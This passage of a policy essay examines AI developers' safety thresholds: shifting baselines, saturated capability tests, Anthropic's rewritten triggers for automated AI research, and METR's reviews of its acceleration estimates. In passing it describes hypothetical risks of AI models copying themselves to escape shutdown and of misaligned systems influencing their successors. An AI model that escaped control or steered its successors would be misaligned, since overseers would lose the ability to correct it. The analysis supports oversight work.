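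Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) instead bases its threshold on whether a model would substantially contribute. This is an improvement, because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack. But assessors have the same difficulty with "substantially" as with "significantly", and they still have to decide what to compare the model with.

A fixed baseline doesn't determine what happens after a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all allowed for weaker safeguards in some cases if their rivals' safeguards are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score because of this provision.

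### The ratchet of open models

The comparison with existing models is especially common in arguments about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models against such baselines, so a developer may make this argument without evidence.

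A careful comparison at release can miss later harm, because two open models that look alike then may differ greatly in what people can turn them into. Users can retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections. Better reasoning can also make misuse more practical if the model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the paper gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

The paper proposes the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This protects against a sudden jump, but it has the same weakness as other moving baselines. If the best closed model scored 100, an open model that scored 105 would get these checks. A year later, with the best closed model at 114, an open model that scored 110 would not get them, despite being more capable than the first.

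A baseline that includes open models can rise but almost never fall. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Microsoft's wording explicitly includes open models, so one careless release by another company could raise the baseline for every later Microsoft model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects comparisons between a developer's current and previous open releases as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

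### Why people may not notice

Williams and colleagues compare this gradual build-up to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Research on fisheries and spaceflight better explains how experts can miss such a change.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and to measure later losses from there. When the next generation began work, stocks had fallen further, and the lower level became normal. Scientists could correctly measure the decline during their careers and still miss most of the total loss. One of Pauly's examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where the tuna later became very rare.

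In AI, a professional generation can last only a few years. Someone who joined a safety team in 2026 may see a model that finds software flaws by itself as ordinary, although it would have alarmed the same team in 2023. If that person judges whether the next model's help is "significant", they start from a higher baseline than the team had in 2023.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, so engineers and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk, and then accepted somewhat worse damage on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that the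 people involved had mostly followed their organisations' rules.

Pauly's scientists had never seen the original state. The shuttle engineers knew exactly what the design required, but they revised their view of what was acceptable because nothing terrible had happened. Safe releases of AI models can be misleading in the same way. If each release had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still get through ten releases without one about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Ten safe releases are therefore poor evidence that the eleventh is safe, especially if it is more capable than the others.

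Neither study shows that AI companies are making these mistakes. The companies also have an advantage over Pauly's scientists because they publish their test results and can keep old models to compare with new ones. But a company that compares each model only with its predecessor gives its staff and the public little reason to look further back.

### The case against a fixed baseline

The strongest reason to let a baseline move is that a fixed one can require safeguards that no longer reduce risk. In the earlier example, a model raises novices' success at making a weapon from 2 in 100, with the tools of 2023, to 6 in 100. Suppose anyone can now download that model, and a company then builds a closed model that helps novices just as much. Measured against the 2023 baseline, the new model crosses the threshold. But if every would-be attacker already has the open model, restricting the new one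 prevents no attacks. The restrictions would cost money and might stop honest biologists from getting useful answers.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to follow it without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed comparison can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, the same advice from a model could become more dangerous, but a comparison with novices using 2023 equipment would not reflect this.

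A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against, because researchers cannot give a control group the internet of 2021 or make people forget what they have since learned from AI. They can estimate such a baseline instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as phishing and a ransomware attack on a small business. It first estimates each risk factor assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimates how much risk is added if all of them use it fully. This gives a stable starting point, but researchers can no longer check the no-AI estimates by experiment.

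These objections apply more strongly to fixed safeguards than to fixed thresholds. A company can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a current baseline to decide which safeguards would help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy took roughly this approach. The company compared a model's abilities with a 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the required safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent protection.

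In the example of the two weapons models, a fixed baseline would require the company to announce that its model had crossed the threshold before arguing that restrictions would achieve little. With a moving baseline, the company could report that nothing important had happened. The announcement matters because governments would learn from it that 6 in 100 novices could now succeed, and would know they might need defences against attackers who already had the open model.

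Anthropic's current policy promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. Alaga and Chen want companies to go further by stating which baseline they are using and being ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. No company can do that alone, and Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise is more likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

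## What happens when the tests run out before the threshold is reached?

A fixed baseline keeps a threshold's definition from shifting upward, but a company still needs tests that can show a model is below the threshold. By 2026 the best models were passing many of those tests, so developers had to write harder ones, combine many tests into an index, or ask their own staff what the models could do.

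### Ruling out an ability

Most capability tests, like the biology quiz, can rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm it, because a harmless model might pass too. The more often harmless models pass, the weaker a pass is as evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model could automate AI research. A model with that ability would pass a certain coding test 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it would pass 20 per cent of the time. A failure would lower the developer's estimate to about 0.7 per cent, and a pass would raise it to about 35 per cent.

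If ordinary models improve until even those without the ability pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. A failure would lower it to about 5 per cent, but failures are now rare. The test has reached saturation, the point at which scores are so high that the test can no longer show that a model lacks an ability.

Using a failed test to rule out a dangerous capability also depends on the test being easier than the dangerous task. Models' abilities are so uneven that one might fail a well-defined programming exercise and still be a great help on a weapons project.

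### How a test wears out

MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to law, is a typical example of a test that ran out. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent three years later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that scores then levelled off at around 90 per cent, partly because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. MMLU's lead author helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4 to 44.7 per cent in a little over a year.

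Tests of dangerous abilities stop being informative in the same way. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges, the hardest of which took expert teams nearly 25 hours. AI World reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17 per cent of them, while Opus 4.6 solved nearly all when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic then declared the test "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", at about the time hacking ability started to matter. Its next major model, Mythos, solved every challenge at the first attempt and reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in real software.

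An exclusion test has to be easier than the dangerous task itself, so an improving model will normally pass the test before reaching the threshold. If the developer has left a buffer, it switches on its safeguards at that point. Otherwise, it must find new evidence while the model is waiting for release.

### A better test or a later threshold?

Replacing a test can be an honest correction. Anthropic's first policy included placeholder tasks to measure how well a model worked on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced them with tasks it considered a stronger check of the same standard, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". This probably improved the measurement without changing the standard. Anthropic also admitted that its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before the change.

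In other cases the threshold moves while its wording stays the same. A company might promise safeguards for any model able to "automate research" and use test A to check. When a model passes A, the company decides that A was too easy and writes test B, which the model fails. A year later another model passes B, and the company writes test C. A model now has to pass C to trigger the safeguards, though the company may have been right each time that the old test was too easy.

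Replacing test A breaks a promise if the company had said that passing it would trigger safeguards, but not if it had described A only as a way to rule the ability out. If the company said nothing beforehand about what a pass would mean, outsiders can't tell whether the replacement is a correction or an excuse.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises this problem about Anthropic's biological tests of November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what higher number would have put it above. A company that doesn't set that number in advance can call every increase too small.

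### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic ran short of tests for automated AI research in late 2025. The threshold then in force, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company repeated a warning from the launches of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

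Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the automated tests that ruled out earlier models, so the company instead surveyed 16 of its researchers on whether the model could do the entry-level job. They said no.

The 16 staff surveyed used the model every day on the work in question, so they could notice failings that a scored task would miss, such as poor judgement about which experiment to run. But even if the company had chosen them at random and all had answered no, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would still include none of those dissenters about 5 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁶). A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but not the errors that colleagues share, and all of them worked for a company that wanted to release the model.

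In May 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

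METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. By the time of the review, METR also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

The second of these reassurances was available only because Opus 4.6 had been in use for months. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of uneventful use to cite. If the model can speed up the development of its successors, a company that waits for such evidence could learn of the danger only after the speed-up has begun.

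Outsiders also had trouble checking the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had to ask the company more than two dozen questions.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it sensibly promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing would have required it to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them, so Anthropic did much of the required work without having to settle whether a model had crossed. But it recorded growing doubt and still declared that the model had not crossed. Its 2025 rule was to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so that doubt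 should have counted in favour of declaring a crossing.

### CoBench and its 85 per cent mark

By August 2026 Anthropic had a new internal test, CoBench, built from problems that its staff had already solved. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic considers that a model scoring 85 per cent would be able to replace its research staff fully. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent.

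Publishing a mark before any model reaches it is a clear improvement on the biological tests, because if a later model scores 86 per cent, the company will have to accept the result or explain publicly why it doesn't. But Anthropic chose the 85 per cent mark itself, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a model could reach the mark and still be poor at deciding what to study.

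Anthropic also left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This makes the test better at distinguishing between strong models, but it lowers every score. Suppose the company started with 200 problems and removed 100 that Mythos Preview always solved. The model's 54.8 per cent on the rest would be about 77 per cent on the full set. Readers who see only the lower figure may think the model is much further from doing the job. If Anthropic removed the newly easy problems again next year, it would also have to recalculate the 85 per cent mark, or the threshold would become harder to reach.

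A more serious problem is that CoBench measures the wrong condition for an early warning. Anthropic's threshold is now met if AI either fully replaces its research staff or doubles the pace of AI progress. CoBench measures replacement, but doubling the pace is much easier. A model that scores 62.8 per cent probably can't replace the staff, but that score doesn't rule out a doubling.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that they had not. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic had also become less confident because its most concrete task-based tests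 had begun to saturate.

The replacements for those tests may not last long either. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. According to thezvi, two months later Mythos 5.2 nearly reached the maximum score on an internal long-horizon task, of which earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters.

Instead of setting tests, a company can also record how much of its work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a prototype index of this kind that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This measure can't reach its ceiling until AI leads all the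 work. But Anthropic compiles it from its own Slack messages and documents, and it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent took people no time and the rest took as long as before, staff would get through the work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, since Claude helps with much of the other work too.

### Time horizons and the missing upper limit

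METR designed its best-known measure to last longer than an ordinary benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To calculate it, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to projects of around 30 hours. It timed people on them, collecting more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Each model then tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

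P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is roughly a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, which implies a b of about 0.86. A model with a 10-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of 10-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 50-hour tasks.

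AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Time horizons can be used to compare GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, with GPT-5, which managed tasks of about three hours, a range too wide for any single quiz to cover.

But METR had few tasks long enough to test the models of 2026. Suppose it had five 30-hour tasks. By the formula, a model with a 30-hour horizon should solve 2.5 on average, and a model with a 60-hour horizon should solve 3.2. If a model solved three, METR couldn't tell which of the two horizons it had, even though one is twice as long as the other.

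The confidence intervals therefore became very wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could shift such an estimate from around 14 hours to 8 or 20. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and would say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

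METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a day's work. But a company trying to show that a model is below a threshold needs an upper bound, which METR could no longer provide.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in the human completion times may have inflated the best models' horizons. Correcting for them might cut the figures by about 30 per cent, though the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60 per cent. The choice of whom to time matters even more. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer between one and three.

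Adding longer tasks would restore the upper limit for a while, but it would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing two people on each of 50 tasks would cost at least $800,000 if each task took 160 hours. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to take part, because some would have to leave their jobs for weeks. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, raising the longest task from 30 to 160 hours would gain about 17 months, minus the time spent building the tasks.

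METR staff are considering cheaper methods, including AI systems that estimate how long a task would take a person. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* calls it plausible that in 2027 METR will be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. That would be a good trade for a threshold about the pace of research, because productivity is much more closely tied to the danger than the time horizon is.

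### What a capability index can add

A capability index gets round saturation by linking old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. In its basic form, the expected score is

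score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))),

where a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

In a made-up case, a is 1 for two tests, A and B, and B is harder. The first model scores 50 per cent on A. The second scores 90 per cent on A and 50 per cent on B. The third takes only B and scores 90 per cent. A score of 90 per cent corresponds to an ability 2.2 units above a test's difficulty, so each model is 2.2 units more able than the one before. The statistician can then compare the first and third models, which took different tests.

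| Model | Test A | Test B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% (predicted) | 0 |
| Second | 90% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Third | 99% (predicted) | 90% | 4.4 |

The second model's scores put both tests on the same scale. If no model had taken both, the statistician couldn't tell whether B was harder than A or the third model was weaker than the second. The index also keeps needing new tests that the best models still fail. Once the third model's successor scores 99 per cent on B, small errors in the test will have a large effect on its estimated ability.

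Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which became the main public evidence about the company's pace of progress. METR compared scores on it from before and after October 2025 and estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, puts the figure at about 1.7 without the latest unreleased models. Anthropic's own estimate in November was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 refits of the data gave a result of 2 or more.

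With a threshold of 2, those 32 results mean that whether a company must act depends on the burden of proof. It would have to act if its policy required action unless it could rule out a doubling, but could wait if the policy required action only when a doubling was more likely than not. Anthropic declared the threshold met that same month, based on expected progress. The index is also slow to show a change of pace. Anthropic first interpreted its data as a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, and adopted the steeper trend only after several more models.

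An index also can't explain why progress has sped up, and Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If that share is applied to the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because of Anthropic's redactions, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

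A single score averages over uneven abilities, so it is least reliable as a guide to any one danger. When Epoch AI built an index from cyber tests alone, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Model 2 shows a similar mismatch for research. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, roughly a month's progress, but 12.5 percentage points above it on CoBench. thezvi guesses that Anthropic had specialised it for internal work. Model 2 would have counted as a minor update under a safeguard tied to the general index.

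### Problems nobody has solved

Some researchers propose testing AI on problems that no human has solved. The FrontierMath benchmark has a section of open problems, and a project called First Proof gives AI systems unsolved questions from working mathematicians. No model can have memorised the answers, nobody has to pay human experts to set a baseline, and scores can exceed the human level.

AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026, which makes such problems more practical as tests but less durable. Rodriguez mentions a mathematical problem that AI helped settle after 87 years. A few years ago, a list of such problems might have looked like a test that would last for decades. Developers can now expect models to solve some of them, but each problem works only once because its solution soon enters the training data of later models. Testers can get around this by giving several models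 the same new batch of problems on the same day.

More importantly, a model's failure to solve open problems can't rule out dangerous capabilities. Failing a test shows that a model can't do a dangerous task only if the test is easier than that task, and a problem no mathematician has solved is probably harder than many dangerous tasks. A model could fail to solve any open problem and still guide a novice through making a known weapon, or double the pace of AI research by running ordinary experiments quickly.

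Success is hard to interpret as well. Mathematicians can check a proof, often with software, so mathematics suits methods that train models on clear right and wrong answers. Researchers have no such check when they choose a research direction. In the same autumn that AI was solving famous problems, Anthropic judged its newest public model to be well below the level of the company's own researchers.

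Open problems are more informative when they come from the dangerous field itself. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme solved one such problem, and it showed directly that a model could find weaknesses experts had missed. But a test like that produces what the threshold is supposed to guard against. A developer that tested its models on the cryptography now protecting banks would need strong security in place before the test began, and so before it knew whether the models were dangerous.

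## How has the threshold for automated AI research changed since 2023?

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for autonomous AI at least five times. In September 2023, the trigger was a model showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. By July 2026, the trigger was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, or a model that could replace the company's whole research staff. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this latest threshold.

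### From self-copying to research

A model that could rent or steal computing time and start copies of itself would be hard to shut down. Because of this risk of escape, Anthropic's first policy treated early signs of the ability as grounds for ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not the model could do research.

According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in the same policy to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, with only high-level thresholds for ASL-4 and no detailed warning sign tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Tests written in advance might have given the company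 a standard to check against in early 2026, when it was relying on a survey of 16 staff.

In that revision, version 2.0, Anthropic demoted self-replication to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or by speeding up AI development so much that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024.

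A model that could spread across the internet but had no talent for research would have crossed only the 2023 threshold, while a brilliant researcher that could not manage its own copies would have crossed only the 2024 one. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, because copying files and renting servers takes ordinary computing skill, and the harm depends mostly on what the copies can do afterwards. But a self-copying model that was good at hacking could cause a great deal of damage without improving any algorithms.

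In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the research threshold into two levels, each with its own safeguards. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to automate entry-level research. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling." (Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how well the software uses it.) The split was sensible because a system that can replace a junior researcher is much less dangerous than one that can double the pace of progress. Anthropic's models approached the lower level first.

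### Three rewrites in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI R&D-4 was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later and dropped the entry-level test as part of a wider rewrite.

Crossing the earlier threshold for automated AI research would have obliged Anthropic to address misalignment risks. The current policy still covers those risks, under a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily. But Anthropic had been struggling to show that its models were below the earlier threshold, and after the change it no longer had to.

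For acceleration, the test in version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, published on 2 April, and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

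The verdict probably depended on which meaning was used. Under the productivity meaning, Anthropic may well have crossed its threshold by the middle of the year if either its staff's estimates or Kwa's calculation was right, but not if Redwood Research's lower estimate was. Under the other meaning, the company believed it was still far from a doubling.

Anthropic's account of the edit is nevertheless plausible, because the 2025 wording already referred to the rate of effective scaling, which measures progress rather than effort. Version 3.0 blurred that meaning, and version 3.1 restored it.

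Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, is much more detailed and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

The second route is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

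- The company must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate must also be double the fastest extended pace the company has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
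- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines doubling the pace of progress as squaring the yearly gain, because gains multiply from year to year. If computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double pace brings a gain of about 81-fold.

### When AI only keeps progress steady

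Under the second condition in version 3.4, AI-driven speed-up does not count if overall progress is constant or slowing, no matter how much of the work AI is doing.

A hypothetical company's models used to improve by 14 points a year on some capability index. The easy ideas run out, and without AI the pace would fall to 7, but AI takes over much of the research and keeps it at 14. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition is not met because it requires double the company's earlier pace, or 28 points a year.

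This makes sense if the only worry is speed, because when models improve at the usual rate, safety teams have as long as before to test each one and governments have as long to respond. It makes less sense if control is also a worry. In the example, AI is responsible for half of the company's progress, so the staff may no longer understand how their newest models were developed, and an AI system with bad aims would have many chances to influence its successors. Close monitoring of the AI systems that do research would be valuable at that stage, but under this threshold it could wait until progress doubled or AI could replace the whole research staff. The separate threshold for misaligned systems addresses some of this risk, though its planned measures are lighter.

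The second condition also allows the threshold to rise. The threshold is double the company's fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions, so it depends heavily on which years the company puts in that category. If that pace was 10 points a year, the threshold is 20. If progress then rises to 15 points a year for three generations of models, and the company attributes the increase to better data or a new training method, the threshold becomes 30. Version 3.0's threshold could not rise this way because its baseline was fixed at the pace from 2018 to 2024. But it would have become easier to meet over time, because advances that didn't come from AI could also push progress past double that pace.

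### One lab under six wordings

A hypothetical lab illustrates how much crossing the threshold depends on which version is used. Its best model can copy itself onto other computers and do everything an entry-level researcher does, but it can't replace the senior staff. AI has made the lab's researchers three times as productive. The lab's models gain 18 points a year on a capability index, compared with an average of 10 between 2018 and 2024. The lab thinks they would still gain 10 points a year without AI's help. Its fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 12 points a year. It does not expect the current pace to change soon.

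| Version | What the lab has to ask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Does the model show early signs of self-replication? | Crossed |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Can it do an entry-level researcher's job, or fit two years of progress into one? | Crossed, by the first route |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two questions, as separate levels | Lower level crossed, higher level not |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Does AI fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one? | Crossed if this means productivity, not crossed if it means progress |
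| 3.1, April 2026 | Has the pace of progress doubled? | Not crossed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Has the pace doubled against both baselines, or can AI replace the whole research staff? | Not crossed |

If the lab sped up to 22 points a year, it would have more than doubled its average for 2018 to 2024 but would still fall short of the 24 that Version 3.4 requires.

The later tests have some justification. A lab that is only 1.8 times as fast as before may need less protection than one that is three times as fast, and self-replication alone turned out to be a poor guide to research ability. But anyone who expected new safeguards at the level set in the 2023 or 2024 policy would have been relying on a trigger that no longer existed.

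### The August verdict and the figure behind it

Anthropic first applied the July wording in its August 2026 Risk Report. By then, Benzinga reported, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. Anthropic concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not doubled the pace of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this verdict with what came after it. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the company was at 1.2 or almost at the threshold.

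The causes were also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. The second belief matters more under version 3.4 because the policy requires only a plausible and substantial contribution.

In its review, published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed its "early warning" threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR therefore found that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a crossing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that would have been a reason to act, whereas the test in the July wording is whether the company observes or expects a doubling.

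### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a larger study on the same day. It had sent four researchers to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Mother Jones. They wanted to know whether progress at the company had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further.

The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and estimates of how much more efficient the company's training methods had become. They also interviewed about 15 staff, though some sensitive topics were off limits. thezvi quotes METR as saying it submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

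METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as it had the right to do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

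METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further limits that METR disclosed. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One member of the team was offered a job by Anthropic during talks with the company and declined, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

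METR's headline estimate was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but this is less certain than its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier pace may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

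METR was confident that the company's computing power for training had not started to grow faster, so that could not explain the change. The company's staff also told METR that the gains came mainly from AI helping people, with only early signs of AI making important contributions by itself.

The index measures well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying which tasks count. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, because the company has not released it. If the same pattern holds at Anthropic, the rate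 of progress on the index could double while the rate of progress in useful research ability rose by less.

### Does 1.9 mean that the threshold was crossed?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in thezvi's account of the study). The policy's wording allows more than one answer to whether the threshold has been crossed.

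Its first comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, which may differ from the old pace. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, as METR guessed, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times its old level (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Progress with AI would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as progress without it. With the same 80 per cent share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

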